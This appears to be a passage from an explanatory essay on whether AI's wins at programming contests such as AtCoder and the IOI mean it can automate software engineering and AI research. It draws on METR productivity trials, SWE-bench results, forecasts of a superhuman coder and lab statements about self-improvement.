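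The testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces. On small cases, both models' programs always matched a slow but reliable program. On large cases, the testers could confirm only that the two models' programs agreed with each other. The models also had only one problem to work on, while the human contestants had seven. The test was informal, but it makes it hard to argue that only an enormous private run could solve problems at this level.

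### Has the lead become permanent?

Weil also forecast that AI would stay ahead "forever". He was wrong about the year, at least for elite contests open to everyone, but he may be right that the lead will last. Understanding AI judged that the 2026 AtCoder finals were probably the last realistic chance for people to beat top AI models. That is plausible, given how large OpenAI's margins were and how quickly the models were improving. But the evidence covers only a few months and very few contests, and NVIDIA's lowest repeat run shows that strong systems don't always win. The ICPC World Finals, scheduled for 15 to 20 November 2026 in Dubai, could provide more evidence.

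There may not be many more contests that both people and AI can enter. AtCoder restricted generative AI in its short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, except for simple code completion (*Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026). For longer contests, it was considering separate divisions for people alone and people using AI (*Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*, 2026). If other sites do the same, people will keep winning contests, but mostly ones that AI cannot enter.

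The forecast fares differently under each standard:

| Standard for "number one" | By 31 December 2025 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Codeforces rating | Not shown | Not shown; Gemini 3 Deep Think's simulated rating was about eighth |
| First in any live contest open to everyone | Met by Sakana AI, not by OpenAI | Met by OpenAI |
| Best score in an elite student contest | Met by OpenAI at the ICPC, unofficially | Met again by NVIDIA at the IOI, unsupervised |
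| First in an elite live contest open to everyone | Missed; OpenAI came second at AtCoder | Met by OpenAI in both AtCoder divisions |
| Ahead of people "forever" | Missed | Plausible, but too early to confirm |

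## What winning contests shows about automating software and AI research

Contest wins would matter far beyond contests if they were the start of a chain like this:

1. AI beats every human at programming contests.
2. The skill that wins contests carries over to software engineering.
3. An AI that can do software engineering can also do AI research.
4. Automated research makes AI progress faster.

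Different people have argued for different steps from winning contests to automating AI research. Weil inferred from contest rankings that coding would be automated. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* makes a similar inference more carefully, concluding that better reasoning also helps with real software tasks. The best-known case for the later steps is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which automated coding greatly speeds up AI research. OpenAI's wins at AtCoder in 2026 mostly settle the claim about contests. The claims about software and AI research need their own evidence because they concern different kinds of work.

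### How a superhuman coder differs from a contest champion

The forecasts behind AI 2027 estimate when AI will reach a milestone called the superhuman coder. As Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it in *Timelines Forecast*, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. The agents must, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, which would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer if they didn't slow each other down.

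The agents must also be able to handle coding tasks in any of the researchers' areas of expertise. Under the definition, people still come up with the research ideas and decide which ones to pursue.

A contest champion can lack almost everything needed to automate software and AI research. At AtCoder, OpenAI's system had to solve only a few precisely stated problems, and it could use as much computing power as OpenAI was willing to pay for. An AI could win every contest and still be too expensive to run in thousands of copies, or struggle to work in a large existing codebase.

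Lifland and Jurkovic based their two models on evidence other than contest results. One extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The other starts from a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with numerical scores, and estimates how much more progress a superhuman coder would require. RE-Bench is much closer to a lab's daily work than any contest, yet Lifland's median estimates for the seven remaining gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

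One of those gaps is in the ability to work from a vague description, without ready-made tests. Lifland estimated that closing it would take six months, Jurkovic estimated three, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 18. Nobody had good data on this, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that their forecast relies heavily on intuition.

As of April 2025, the overall median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for the FutureSearch forecasters. Even people who expected very fast progress put this milestone years after Altman's date for first place in contests. In May, Lifland revised both models, and their medians moved two years later.

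### Evidence that the skill carries over

OpenAI tested two systems on the same six problems from the 2024 IOI. The first, o1-ioi, competed live using a hand-designed procedure. Engineers split each problem into its separately scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote code to generate random test inputs. Software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them, scored the groups, and submitted the most promising candidates, starting with the hardest subtask. The system earned 213 points out of 600, whereas 50 programs picked at random would have earned about 156.

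OpenAI later ran o3 on the problems without this machinery. The model received each problem whole and wrote about a thousand programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had also learned to check its own work during RL training. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

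General training had thus replaced contest-specific engineering. This removes one reason to doubt that contest skill would transfer to other work, since a software company would have no use for a procedure for choosing among IOI subtasks. But o3 was solving only contest problems, so the comparison cannot show how well it would do at anything else.

OpenAI's tests on software tasks are more direct evidence. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix 500 real issues from software projects by changing the existing code. On this benchmark, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The models also improved at contests over the same period.

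However, contest and software scores did not always improve by similar amounts. OpenAI also used HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that involve several files and come without public tests. The gain in Codeforces rating from GPT-4o to o1-preview was nearly equal to the gain from o1-preview to o1. On Astra, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 10 points, but o1 beat o1-preview by only 3, reaching 64%. A big improvement in contests can evidently come with a small one in software. Even where both scores rose, practice on contest problems may not have caused the gains in software, because o3's training may have included software tasks too.

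A result from November 2026 is stronger evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond contests. Altman had said in Tokyo that OpenAI's latest model was not so good at inventing totally new algorithms. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, contains a new algorithm that researchers had sought for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For a network of size n, the new method takes time proportional to n, while the best earlier method that made no random choices took time proportional to n·α(n), where α(n) grows extremely slowly.

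The three computer scientists wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the question a huge open problem and says his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it.

Unlike a contest problem, this one came with no guarantee of a solution, so the result is evidence against the view that these models can only recombine known tricks to reach answers people have already found. It is weaker evidence about software engineering, because the problem has an exact statement and experts can check a proposed solution line by line. The practical benefit is also close to zero, because α(n) is at most 4 for any network that could fit in a computer.

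### One contest problem and one bug report

Most software work is quite different from solving contest problems. Suppose users of an open-source spreadsheet program complain that exporting a file sometimes loses the last row. The table compares this invented bug with the contest problem of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The project's size and the time needed are averages from a trial by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

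| Feature | Largest-total problem | Missing-row bug |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exact input, output and time limit | A complaint; the developer must find out when the row disappears |
| Existing code | None | About 1.1 million lines, by hundreds of people |
| Time needed | Minutes for a strong contestant | About two hours for someone who knows the project |
| Who judges the result | A computer, within seconds | Usually another developer, who may ask for changes |
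| Quality of the code | Irrelevant if the program passes | Must meet the project's standards and leave other features working |
| Afterwards | Nobody uses the program again | Other people maintain it for years |

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can grade the solutions. A training program could likewise reward any change to fix the spreadsheet bug that passes the project's tests, but those tests may miss the rare case that caused the complaint, and they don't measure whether the next developer will understand the code.

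AI should therefore reach the top in contests well before it can replace a good engineer, which fits Altman's caveat that a coding agent still needed a lot of research. But contests and engineering differ only in degree, because developers can write tests for a lot of software, and the gains on SWE-bench Verified show that models can improve quickly where they do.

### Experiments with working programmers

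METR ran its trial from February to June 2025, while Altman and Weil were making their forecasts. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the equivalent of a coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

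so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so they had taken longer with AI than without it.

The trial shows that a model with impressive test scores won't necessarily speed up skilled people. The developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were not the strongest contest models. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less room for an assistant to help. The finding that has held up best is that developers were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

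METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). It estimated that the 47 newcomers took 4% less time (with an interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their hours hard to count. The tools had become so popular that METR could no longer measure their effect with this design.

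Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's judgment of their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nonessential interactive dashboard.

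Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when participants in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. However, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier results.

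Individual speed also does not guarantee that a company produces more, because human review can be a bottleneck that contests do not have. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms shipped. The time saved in writing code went into human review, where delays grew by 49% and requests nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* on the French site Developpez.com.

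### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He expected that programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it.

The six months ended in September 2025. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that AI was generating 50% of Google's new production code that autumn and 75% by April 2026. METR estimated in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code made about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Other AI tools contributed too, but the total would have to be more than 20 times that figure to reach 90%. Amodei said in October 2025 that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Across the industry, AI's share of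 code was rising as he had predicted, but it did not reach 90% by his date.

Even if AI wrote a very high share of code, that would not mean it had automated programming. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A developer who tells an agent what to change, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second has done a good part of the job without writing any code.

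### From software to AI research

Programming is a large part of AI research, but researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and work out what they mean. If coding takes up a share p of their time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half of the job is coding and AI does it 30 times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.9. Instant coding would raise that to 2. To speed up research much more, AI must take over other parts of the job. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that the first superhuman coder would also have at least the research judgment of a typical researcher at a leading lab. That is a separate prediction, because their definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require such judgment.

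The minimum spanning tree result shows that AI can sometimes supply the ideas too. But it comes from a field where a correct proof is enough to establish a result. In AI research, it may take an expensive experiment to find out that a promising idea for training a model is worthless, and the results of a small experiment may not hold in a large one.

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, goals that cover more than coding. The first date has passed, but judging whether a model counts as an "intern" is about as hard as judging whether it is "number one". A model that produces the main ideas for solving a famous open problem has done more than most interns ever will. But proving a theorem doesn't test whether the model can interpret a supervisor's vague request or notice when an experiment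 has gone wrong, which an intern also has to do.

### Is AI speeding up AI progress?

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that agents able to reach top scores on RE-Bench might make many researchers 50% more productive. They guessed that limited computing power would reduce this to 15% faster algorithmic progress, which means getting more out of the same hardware. Jurkovic assumed that algorithmic progress accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024. On these figures, overall progress would be only 7% or 8% faster.

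Jurkovic's assumption of one half may be too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. If so, automating the search for better algorithms would matter more than Jurkovic assumed. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab with thousands of AI researchers would still lack the computing power to run all their experiments at once.

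There is little evidence from inside the labs, and Google DeepMind's statements differ. In the October report that Decrypt covered, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

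Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a growing share of the work to keep progress steady. The article also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, but a lab can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The October finding is better evidence because it came from measurements over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu was describing his own company's success in an interview. But Google has released newer models since October, and a recent acceleration might not have been visible in the index yet.
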